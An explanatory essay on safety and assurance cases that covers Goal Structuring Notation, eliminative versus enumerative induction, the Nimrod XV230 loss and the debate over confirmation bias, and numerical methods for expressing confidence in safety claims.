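# Why safety and software assurance researchers turned to eliminative reasoning

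## What a safety case is and why confidence in one is hard to judge

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or operates the system writes the case, and a regulator, independent assessor or certification body reads it before deciding whether to accept the system. Since 2012 some researchers have proposed that these readers judge a case by the reasons for doubt that its authors have found and removed, and give less weight to the amount of favourable evidence. Reasoning by elimination is much older than safety engineering. It entered the field because engineers had no agreed way to judge how much confidence a safety case deserved.

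The definition says "acceptably" safe because, as Kelly (2003) explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, absolute safety is out of reach. The aim is to convince someone that the system is safe enough, by some standard of tolerable risk. The definition specifies a setting because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly, and Kelly invites readers to try arguing that a house-brick is safe. A "system" can be a network of pipes, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures. For critical properties other than safety, such as security or reliability, engineers speak of an assurance case, which Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, treats as a straightforward generalisation of the safety case.

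*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Serious accidents, including the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform disaster and the Clapham rail disaster, later changed how regulators worked in other industries. According to Kelly, the companies involved had safety standards and knew about safety, but had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about it systematically. Until then, regulators had mostly written detailed rules, and companies claimed safety by complying with them. Under a safety case regime, a company has to make its own argument for safety.

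In the United Kingdom, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they can enter service. Matsuno and Yamamoto (2013) note in *An implementation of GSN community standard* that ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, also requires one. BlackBerry QNX wrote six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016 for the embedded operating system it sells, and each satisfied the auditors who issued the product's safety certificates. But wide adoption is weak evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases work and describe the evidence for their value as poor.

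### A small case and its gaps

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein wrote *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They use a small example in which a system is safe because its designers have eliminated hazards A and B. Two pieces of evidence, such as test results, show that hazard A is gone, and a third shows the same for hazard B.

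"The system is safe" is a claim, a true-or-false statement that the author tries to support. It is the top claim, and "hazard A is gone" is a claim below it. The test results are evidence, the data on which the argument ultimately rests. An inference is a step from evidence to a claim, or from lower claims to a higher one. Authors often don't write down the rule that justifies an inference. Here, the rule for the top inference is roughly that if all hazards are gone, the system is safe.

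Engineers commonly draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), sets out the symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A circle holds a reference to evidence, and a parallelogram holds the reasoning that connects one level of claims to the next. In GSN, the small case has one rectangle at the top, two beneath it and three circles at the bottom, with arrows running down from each claim to its support. Kelly's list of early applications includes the avionics of the Eurofighter, the controls of Rolls-Royce Trent engines and the extension of London's Jubilee Line.

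The notation addressed a practical problem. Kelly had reviewed safety cases that contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but hardly explained how the analysis bore on safety, so the reader had to guess at the argument. He wrote that a company could have a document with "Safety Case" on the cover and still not have a safety case. A diagram makes the argument visible, but the GSN standard points out that it does not make the argument true.

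A diagram of the small case would show a gap in the top step. The tests concern hazards A and B, while the unwritten rule concerns all hazards. The step holds only if A and B are the complete list, and nobody can show that they are. Goodenough and colleagues concede that a hazard analysis is unlikely to catch everything, since the system's surroundings may change and people may use it in ways nobody imagined. GSN has a symbol for this kind of premise. In an example from the standard, an author argues from the elimination of all hazards and attaches an oval that reads "All credible hazards have been identified". The oval carries the letter A, for assumption, which the standard defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so the author offers no support for the premise on which the whole strategy depends.

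The lower steps have gaps too. The engineers may have changed the system since running the tests, in which case even a fully accurate report can provide little evidence about the version now awaiting approval. The method for deciding whether a test passed may also be wrong.

*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, gives a medical example that has both kinds of gap. Users enter settings into a medical device through a keypad, and the claim is that the keypad's design will not lead them to make errors. The case covers three sources of error: pressing two keys at once, misreading an ambiguous marking, and a single press that registers twice. For the markings, the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that contain no user errors. But there may be a fourth source of error that nobody listed. The review does not support the claim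 if the reviewers looked at a superseded design. And the logs may be free of errors only because too few people tried the keypad, or because the people who did were unlike its eventual users.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible. The premises give good reason to accept the conclusion, but the conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true, and new information can overturn the argument at any time. More testing and better record-keeping narrow the gaps in a safety case but do not make it a proof.

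### How confident, and on what grounds?

Without proof, a reader has to decide how much confidence a safety case deserves and what that confidence rests on. Goodenough and colleagues opened their 2012 report with these questions and wrote that no adequate answers existed. Part of the difficulty is that "confidence" can mean either how likely the claim is to be true or how justified someone is in believing it.

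Goodenough and colleagues use an example to show the difference between confidence as likelihood and confidence as justification. Suppose a program consists of four blocks of code, and each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an error so serious that any run of that block fails. Before any testing, the probability that the whole program is free of such errors is 0.999 to the fourth power, or about 0.996. If one test then runs successfully through three of the blocks, the probability rises to 0.999. The test barely changes the likelihood, but it adds a great deal of justification, because nobody had examined the program before. Goodenough and colleagues treat confidence as justification. Other researchers hold that it is a probability, and the field has not settled the dispute.

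Rushby uses "confidence" to mean the strength of a belief. He argues that fully knowing a system's safety would take omniscience, so people can at best reach a well-justified belief. He starts from a UK Ministry of Defence definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and observes that the first two criteria seem subjective. Two competent assessors could therefore read the same case and disagree, with no procedure for deciding who is right.

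Those who judge a safety case also cannot wait for experience to show whether the system is safe. Rushby cites the rule for airliners, which is that catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. He puts that life at between a hundred million and a billion flights. No test programme includes nearly that many flights, so whoever certifies the aircraft has to rely on the argument.

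In the years before 2012, engineers judged confidence in safety cases crudely. Goodenough and colleagues quote a description of engineers "traffic lighting" the evidence in a diagram, marking how good each item looked to them. They also quote Alan Wassyng and colleagues, who complained in 2011 that safety cases lacked any objective, repeatable way to assess confidence and thought this was arguably the most important research problem. The problem remains open, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, still approach confidence from four separate directions, only one of which is probability.

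### Confirmation bias and the case for elimination

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved and begins from the claim that it is safe. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Habli and colleagues, who are sympathetic to safety cases, reject some criticisms of them but consider this one credible. The loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006 became the standard example of the problem.

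In a classic 1960 experiment, described in *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, the psychologist Wason told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and after each set they learned whether it fitted. The rule was that each number is larger than the one before. The common wrong answer is even numbers in ascending order, according to Oxford University Press's *The 2-4-6 Task Result Page*, a debriefing for students who repeat the task. People who hold that theory try 8, 10, 12 and then perhaps 20, 22, 24, and learn each time that the numbers fit.

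Wason deliberately chose a rule so broad that every set which fitted the obvious guess also fitted the true rule. A person who tried only such sets would never learn that the guess was wrong. They had to try a set that didn't fit the guess, such as 3, 5, 7. Six of the 29 people reached the right rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one reached no conclusion. Wason judged that the nine "were unable, or unwilling to test their hypotheses". An engineer who tests a system only under the conditions its designers planned for is in a similar position, since a safe system and a dangerous one may both pass.

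People do sometimes look for contrary evidence. The undergraduates in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but changed strategy when they also had to come up with them. Number puzzles are very different from engineering, but the result gives some reason to think that the person who wrote a safety case is badly placed to judge it. The GSN standard already calls for authors and approvers to examine an argument critically for bias, but that instruction doesn't give them a method for doing so.

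Wason had described his experiment as a contrast between enumerative and eliminative induction. Enumerative induction means counting favourable instances. Eliminative induction supports a hypothesis by ruling out the ways in which it could be false. Suppose that a cyclist wants to know whether her brakes will hold on a steep descent. She can count the two hundred rides through town on which they held, or she can check for whatever might make them fail on this hill, such as worn pads, a frayed cable or wet rims. Another flat ride would add to the count but would not show whether the cable is frayed. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, argues that the main weakness of counting instances is that it has no built-in measure of how strongly they support the conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues took the eliminative approach from Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who first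 proposed it, and L. Jonathan Cohen, who developed it in the twentieth century. In their version, a passed test has value only for the particular doubt it removes. They sorted such doubts into three kinds and called the number removed Baconian probability.

Elimination does not close the gap at the top of the small case, because the cyclist will not check for brake fluid boiling if she has never heard of it. Philosophers know this problem well. According to the abstract of a 2026 UC Irvine talk, *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, unforeseen alternatives have undone influential eliminative arguments in the past. Goodenough and colleagues accept that someone can always raise another doubt, and report that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that engineers already stop when they decide they have dealt with enough doubts, and that a written list at least lets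 a reviewer see where they stopped.

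## 2001 to 2014: the Nimrod safety case and the charge of confirmation bias

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. The first Nimrod, XV230, entered service with Britain's Royal Air Force in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 service personnel on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about eighteen months earlier. They had recorded the hazard of a catastrophic fire from the duct that started the XV230 fire, and the Ministry of Defence had rated it "Tolerable".

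The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Critics of safety cases have since cited the accident to argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe overlook its dangers. Haddon-Cave's findings partly support that argument, but he also found rushed work, unread reports and deliberate concealment, which call for different remedies.

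### How engineers made the case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

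Haddon-Cave writes in the executive summary of his review that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when it handed over the work in 2004. Many hazards came with only a vague recommendation for further work. Some carried both labels, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from a duct that carried hot air.

At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully and QinetiQ's representatives did not read them at all, but both signed off the work.

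The project team then had to rate the seriousness of the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to a news report reposted in the aviation forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion*, the team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest into the deaths that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the part of the aircraft where the fire began as "improbable". He admitted that the hazard should have had a higher grade and that the team should have taken further action.

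Three months after that meeting, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The project team completed the safety case the following March with the fire risk still in place.

### The fire

Enemy forces were close to the crash site, so investigators had to cut their work there short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. After seven months, a military Board of Inquiry concluded that the hot duct had probably ignited fuel that had collected in a compartment known as the No. 7 tank dry bay. Haddon-Cave agreed, and concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. He considered a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source. The crew could not reach the fire, and no automatic system protected that part of the fuselage (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

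The danger had built up in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a further hot-air system to it in about 1979, and fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. After that, fuel could escape close to something hot enough to ignite it. Haddon-Cave called the loss "an accident waiting to happen" in a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

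### Haddon-Cave's findings

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He called the one that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence produced "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

The complacency came from a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to expect the safety case to find anything, so they treated it as paperwork. They were relying on enumerative induction, in which each success counts as further support for a claim, and this can mislead. When work on the safety case began, the aircraft had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for only about the last twelve of those years. The earlier flights were good evidence only about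 the aircraft as it was before that equipment was fitted. Even the later flights showed only that fuel and heat had not yet combined to cause a catastrophic fire.

Haddon-Cave attributed the failures partly to a shared belief, but he also singled out ten individuals for significant criticism: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had run the Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the ministry that supported equipment in service. He found that BAE Systems had planned the work poorly and cut corners. The project team had let a relatively junior person manage the safety case without enough supervision, and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit it.

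Haddon-Cave also described the pressure on these people. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* explains that the logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while its staff went through repeated reorganisations. A former senior RAF officer told him that ambitious people had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to master their budgets. A review team had warned in 1998 that falling resources and rising demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, and officials had dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level" comment. Baber said that he had at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave thought that this partly explained why Baber gave the safety case too little attention, but did not excuse him.

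The review also covers safety cases in general. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, reproduces twelve common shortcomings that Haddon-Cave identified. Many concern how organisations produce and store documents. For example, companies hire consultants who may never have seen the aircraft and leave out the people who fly and maintain it. Operators at RAF Kinloss, where Nimrods were based, did not know the Nimrod safety case existed, and only one computer terminal at BAE Systems gave full access to it.

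One shortcoming on Haddon-Cave's list is that safety cases argue that a system is safe "rather than examining why hazards might render a platform unsafe", and so tend to be self-fulfilling prophecies. He also endorsed a list of traps that Tim Kelly had published in 2008. One is the "apologetic" safety case, whose writers explain away an uncomfortable fact because redesigning the system would cost too much. Another is a diagram that includes the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to a hazard log, where the position is less simple.

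There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond one aircraft. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reports seeing safety cases that reflect a "good news culture", in which authors play down difficulties and expert judgement nearly always supports the claim. Its guide tells inspectors to assume that a plant is unsafe until someone proves it safe. The guide shows that the pattern recurs, since it lists problems that inspectors have met, but it doesn't give their frequency.

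### From safety cases to "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change their purpose. He proposed that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short and rename them "Risk Cases". Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his reason, which was to focus attention on the fact that they "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the review, gives his definition of a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are managed to a level as low as reasonably practicable. In British safety law, this means roughly that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth.

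Under the new name, an author starts by asking what the risks are and what has been done about each, rather than whether the aircraft is safe. Anyone who has watched the aircraft fly for 30 years can easily say that it is safe, but would need more than the flying record to identify the risks and explain how each was handled. However, a Risk Case still concludes that the risks are under control, and the people who write it may want to reach that conclusion just as much.

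The name did not last, and the later British military manual *MASSC Issue 3* calls the document an "Air System Safety Case". The manual's worked example begins with the claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. The example assumes that all credible hazards have been identified, which is a weakness of such arguments, but the manual requires authors to justify this assumption elsewhere in the case. The notation standard described earlier lets them leave it unsupported.

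### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of the charge in 2011, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argued that the bias comes from the assignment. A team told to show that its system is safe knows the conclusion before it starts, so it looks for and finds evidence that supports it. Leveson proposed that analysts instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

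The argument holds even if everyone is honest. Suppose that an engineer has ten years of maintenance records for a fuel coupling, with few reported leaks. If her task is to show that the coupling is safe, she will cite the records as good evidence. If her task is to work out how the coupling could cause a fire, she will ask whether ground crews report small leaks and what hot equipment lies underneath. Only the second task gives her a reason to look beyond the records. Most systems work most of the time, so an engineer looking for evidence of safety will nearly always find some. A reader therefore learns little from seeing favourable evidence in a safety case, because the case would have contained some even if the system were dangerous.

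An independent reader could correct this by asking the questions that the author did not. Leveson doubted that regulators would. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a February 2014 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as their adversary.

The Nimrod loss fits much of this account, but it is weaker evidence against safety cases than some descriptions suggest. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* states that Haddon-Cave's report named reliance on safety cases among the main causes of the loss. Haddon-Cave called the military safety case regime ineffective and wasteful. But in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he also described preparing the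 Nimrod safety case as the best opportunity anyone had to prevent the accident. On his account, BAE Systems and the ministry wasted that opportunity by doing the work badly. One accident cannot show whether the same people, under the same pressure, would have done better with another method.

### Wilkinson's reply

In December 2011, Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had helped develop the safety case regime for North Sea oil and gas, published a reply to Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and he revised his reply in 2014. He called her paper useful but flawed. He objected most strongly to her statement that some industries, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. She gave no source for it, he wrote, and the published North Sea figures did not support it. But his own figures don't allow a comparison of accident rates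 before and after the regime began because, as he acknowledged, they started several years later, in the late 1990s.

Wilkinson also thought that Leveson relied too much on the Nimrod and too little on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra had found good support for the view that offshore safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. If that is right, writing a safety case can make people notice dangers, which is the opposite of what Leveson feared. But Vectra reported perceived benefits, and a company that has spent a lot of money on a safety case may be inclined to think that it helped.

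Wilkinson largely agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias. He wrote that her points were important and that the British and Australian offshore regimes relied on rigorous challenge by a regulator for this reason. He also observed that detailed rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that a company will be safe if it follows them. A company that follows every rule may stop looking for dangers that the rules do not mention.

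Wilkinson's remedy depends on who challenges the safety case. Staff at QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, signed off reports they had not read. Wilkinson could fairly answer that QinetiQ was not a regulator and could not ground the aircraft, and he called the Nimrod "a seriously flawed safety case model". But if Rae's summary of Leveson is correct, Leveson claimed that even a conscientious regulator tends to adopt the author's point of view, and Wilkinson offered no evidence about how often regulators resist that tendency.

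### Was it confirmation bias?

Some engineers on the mailing list disputed the term. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, replied to Rae by asking why civil aviation did not have the same problem "in spades" if confirmation bias was so serious. He meant the engineers who check aircraft designs for the American regulator, who also read evidence from companies seeking approval.

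A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), called himself a "confirmation bias fundamentalist" who wanted people to keep to the original use of the term. He accepted that a safety case regime might lead people to judge systems safe by mistake more often than a regime of specific required measures, but he would not call the reason confirmation bias. He also noted that a poor argument for safety does not show that a system is dangerous, since some systems with poor arguments turn out to be acceptably safe in operation. A reader who had recognized in 2005 that the Nimrod safety case was poor would have known that nobody had shown the aircraft to be safe, but someone would still have had to examine the duct to learn that it was dangerous.

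Another message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* offers some evidence against a general bias. The writer knew companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety case regimes, and he saw no difference in how assessors approached the two. This is one person's experience, but it compares the two systems directly. He thought particular regulations could create biases, however. His example was a provision in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, that lets a company claim that existing software is "proven in use". He considered its requirements weak. The provision can lead to the same kind of argument as the one based on the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, in which a good record under earlier conditions replaces an analysis of the new ones.

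The dispute matters because calling the failure confirmation bias suggests that the remedy is to look for contrary evidence. That remedy suits the people in Wason's number experiment, who were already testing their guesses and needed only to choose better tests. The analysts at BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open, so on many questions they had not finished testing. They needed time, supervision and a reason to think the work mattered, and advice to look for contrary evidence would not have given them any of these.

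The project team's treatment of H73 looks more like confirmation bias, since the term also covers how people interpret evidence. The team gave an unresolved fire hazard a reassuring grade, perhaps because its members already believed the aircraft was safe. They may also have been busy, badly supervised or unaware of how little analysis BAE Systems had done. The review documents all of these conditions, so nobody can say how much the belief contributed.

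Researchers who favour safety cases have since taken the charge seriously without accepting all of Leveson's criticisms. Habli and colleagues find the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject the objection that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hawkins, one of those colleagues, went further in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. He compared Leveson's criticisms with Haddon-Cave's and concluded that the two had identified largely the same problems, including confirmation bias. On his account, a compelling case needs to start from managing risk, and the people writing it cannot take safety for granted. Hobbs (2015) was more pessimistic, writing in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that avoiding the bias entirely is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

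### What a list of doubts could have changed

Later authors cite the Nimrod as a reason for engineers to write down their doubts about each claim and show how they have dealt with them. This practice might have prevented some of the failures that led to the loss of XV230, but not others.

BAE Systems had already listed the duct hazard as H73 without the method, but an unresolved hazard did not stop the case from moving forward. If the rules had required the company to state, next to the top claim, how many doubts remained, it would have had to admit that 40% of the hazards were open or give a false figure. The project team and QinetiQ would have seen the admission even if they read only the first page. This is probably the strongest reason to think the method would have helped, and it depends more on where the number appears than on any change in how engineers think.

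A duty to record doubts might also have exposed the weakness of the "Tolerable" rating. Anyone asked why that rating could be wrong would have had to consider how often fuel leaked and how often ducts failed. Haddon-Cave found that nobody had been monitoring trends in leaks or analysing the history of duct failures, so the team would have had to record that it lacked the information its judgement depended on. When the duct in XV227 ruptured in November 2004, four months before the case was complete, a written doubt about duct failures would have given engineers an obvious place to report the rupture.

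It is less clear that a list of doubts would have included fuel overflowing during refuelling, which Haddon-Cave considered the most likely source of the fire. He relied partly on evidence that emerged after the Board of Inquiry, but he believed competent engineers would have identified the risk from the refuelling equipment when they prepared the safety case. The air and ground crews, who knew most about how the aircraft behaved in use, were too little involved in that work. Asking the same analysts to list more doubts would not have given them the crews' knowledge.

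The method would also have done little about the conduct of the people involved. A company willing to mislead its customer about open hazards can leave awkward doubts off a list, and an adviser who signs reports without reading them can sign that list without reading it. The logistics organisation would still have had to cut its costs by 20%, and the junior person managing the case would still have lacked supervision.

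The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" might also have survived a list of doubts. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had a procedure for identifying, assessing and reducing hazards, but they turned it into paperwork because they did not expect to find anything. They could have treated a list of doubts as one more form to complete, and again dismissed the fire as improbable.

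## 2003 to 2016: attempts to express confidence as a number

The Nimrod team graded a fire hazard with words such as "Tolerable" and "improbable". A reader cannot tell from these words how sure the team was, but could from a probability. Researchers had experimented with numerical confidence since the 1990s. In 2003 Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood discussed what affects confidence in an assurance case but, as Goodenough and colleagues note, did not yet propose a way to measure it. In most of the schemes that researchers published later, an assessor gives a probability or similar score to each piece of evidence or low-level claim, and a set of rules turns these into a figure for the top claim. Nešić (2021) explains that the assessor can then accept the claim if the figure is above a threshold set in advance.

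### Twenty claims at 95%

Suppose that a top claim holds only if twenty lower claims all hold, one for each hazard, and that an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the lower claims are independent, the probability that all twenty hold is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The assessor might have accepted each claim separately, but she would have to conclude that the top claim is probably false. To be 95% sure of the top claim, she would have to be about 99.7% sure of each lower one.

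The answer changes if the claims depend on one another. Suppose all twenty safeguards use the same model of valve, and only a design fault in that valve could defeat them. The twenty claims are then true or false together, so the top claim has a probability of 0.95. If ten safeguards use one model and ten use another, with independent faults, the probability is 0.95 times 0.95, or about 0.90. The probability can also be zero. An inspector who knows that exactly one of twenty crates is defective, but not which one, can be 95% sure that any given crate is sound and certain that they are not all sound.

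The same twenty figures are therefore compatible with any answer from 0 to 0.95, so an assessor also needs to know how the claims are connected. Many researchers recorded these connections in a Bayesian belief network, a graph of uncertain statements from which software calculates the probability of a conclusion. Each statement is a node, and an arrow shows that one statement directly affects how likely another is. For each node, the assessor fills in a table of how likely the statement is for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it. In the valve example, one node for the valve design would have arrows to all twenty claims. BlackBerry QNX was among the companies that used such networks.

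### Confidence in integrity levels

In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who estimates that a shutdown system will fail once in a thousand demands is uncertain about the system's behaviour, since she cannot say on which demand it will fail. She should also be uncertain about the estimate itself, because her data may be poor or her model wrong. Bloomfield and his co-authors thought that the field had long neglected this second kind of uncertainty, and they proposed to express it as a probability too, in the sense of a person's degree of belief.

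They applied the idea to safety integrity levels, the grades that the standard IEC 61508 uses to state how reliable a safety function must be. At level 2, a function that acts only when called upon fails on between one in a thousand and one in a hundred demands. Level 1, the next band down, allows ten times as many failures. Suppose an assessor thinks the most likely failure rate is 0.003, well inside level 2, but admits she could be wrong. The true rate cannot be below zero, but it could be many times higher than 0.003, so the more doubt she has, the higher her average estimate becomes. That average is the probability she should give to a failure on the next demand.

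The average rate in their model is 0.004 when she has a little doubt and 0.01, on the border of level 1, when she has a lot. Once her confidence that the system meets level 2 falls below about 67%, the average is in level 1, although she still considers 0.003 the most likely rate.

Twelve experts from several European countries then judged a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it met level 2 or better, yet their beliefs implied an average failure rate of 0.01, the worst level 2 allows. The experiment was small, and Bloomfield and colleagues used it mainly to show that their lopsided curve of doubt was plausible. They thought it supported experienced assessors' habit of treating a system as level 1 when the evidence points to level 2. Assessors of the computer protection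 system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had done something similar, weakening the reliability claim tenfold because they had doubts about how the software was developed.

Few experts can describe their beliefs as a complete probability distribution. One might say only that she is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the most pessimistic reading of such a statement, in which the system fails on exactly one demand in a thousand if she is right and on every demand if she is wrong. If *x* is her doubt and *y* is the failure rate she claims, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.001, this is about 0.011, eleven times the rate she claimed, and nearly all of it comes from her 1% doubt. To guarantee one in a thousand on this reading, she could claim one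 in ten thousand instead, but she would have to be about 99.91% confident of that.

The pessimistic reading is extreme, since a system that fails on every demand would rarely get through testing, but it shows that a reliability claim means little without a statement of confidence. Two of the three researchers had taken part in a study of computers in the British nuclear industry, which recommended that claims be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", to match the rule that risks be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted the recommendation by 2007. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues returned to such cautious claims. They expected cases built on these claims to keep relying on expert judgement, because nobody can remove all the uncertainty.

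### When a second argument lowers confidence

An engineer who doubts one argument for a claim can add another. A British defence standard suggested supporting claims about software with a logical proof that the program is correct and, separately, with statistical testing. Engineers call each line of argument a leg. They hope that if one leg is unsound, the other will still support the claim.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, warned against multiplying the doubts about two legs of an argument, because this assumes that the doubts are independent. If each leg alone justifies 90% confidence, multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 1% doubt, or 99% confidence. Suppose one leg is a proof and the other is testing. The proof shows that a program matches its specification, the written statement of what it should do, and gives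 little assurance if the specification is wrong. Testing relies on an oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is correct. An engineer who misunderstands what the system should do may make the same mistake in both the specification and the oracle.

Littlewood and Wright built a Bayesian belief network of this situation with six variables, among them the system's true failure rate and the correctness of the specification and the oracle. They studied the best possible outcome, in which the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds. In one reasonably plausible example, the proof cut the doubt that remained after testing by two-thirds. But they found that a second leg that entirely supports the claim can leave an expert less confident than the first leg did alone.

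An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 systems have all passed their tests. In 900 of them the specification is sound, and 891 of these are safe enough. In the other 100 both the specification and the oracle are faulty, so passing the tests is weak evidence of safety, and only 50 are safe enough. In total 941 systems are safe enough, so anyone who picks one at random can be about 94% confident that it is safe enough.

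The engineers now attempt a proof for every system. Sound specifications are demanding, so proofs against them succeed for only 297 of the 891 safe systems and none of the nine unsafe ones. The faulty specifications leave out the difficult requirements, so proofs against them are easy and succeed for 45 of the 50 safe systems and 45 of the 50 unsafe ones. Of the 387 systems with a successful proof, 342 are safe enough, so confidence in a system with a successful proof is about 88%.

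The proof lowers confidence because it succeeds more often when the specification is faulty. A successful proof is therefore some evidence of a faulty specification, which is also a reason to distrust the tests. Goodenough and colleagues summarized the result by saying that the second argument can cast doubt on elements of the first. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. But someone who multiplied the two doubts together would report a gain in confidence in every case, even when there was a loss.

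### A demand for measurement and a qualitative alternative

These studies used probability to expose mistakes in informal reasoning, but an assessor with a real safety case still had to find the numbers to put in. In 2011, Wassyng and colleagues complained about the lack of an objective, repeatable assessment, and Goodenough and colleagues quoted that complaint. Wassyng and colleagues thought that software safety cases needed scientific principles and measurements like those used in older branches of engineering, such as civil engineering. They doubted that safety cases in their existing form were suitable for certifying software at all.

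In the same year, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a method without numbers. They divided a safety case into a safety argument for why the system is safe and a separate confidence argument for why a reader should trust the safety argument. They wrote that engineers who mixed the two tended to produce a larger and "often rambling" argument whose main structure was hard to see.

Goodenough and colleagues describe a scheme in which a small black square on the safety argument diagram marks each place where a reader might want reassurance, such as the step from "both hazards are gone" to "the system is safe". The matching part of the confidence argument has to support three claims: there is credible support for the step, the argument's authors have identified the gaps in that support, and the remaining gaps are acceptable. Goodenough and colleagues point out that nobody could write all this for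 every step of a very large case, so engineers would have to start with the riskiest steps. The scheme shows a reader where to look for weaknesses, but two assessors can still disagree about whether a gap is acceptable, so it does not provide the repeatable measurement that Wassyng and colleagues had asked for.

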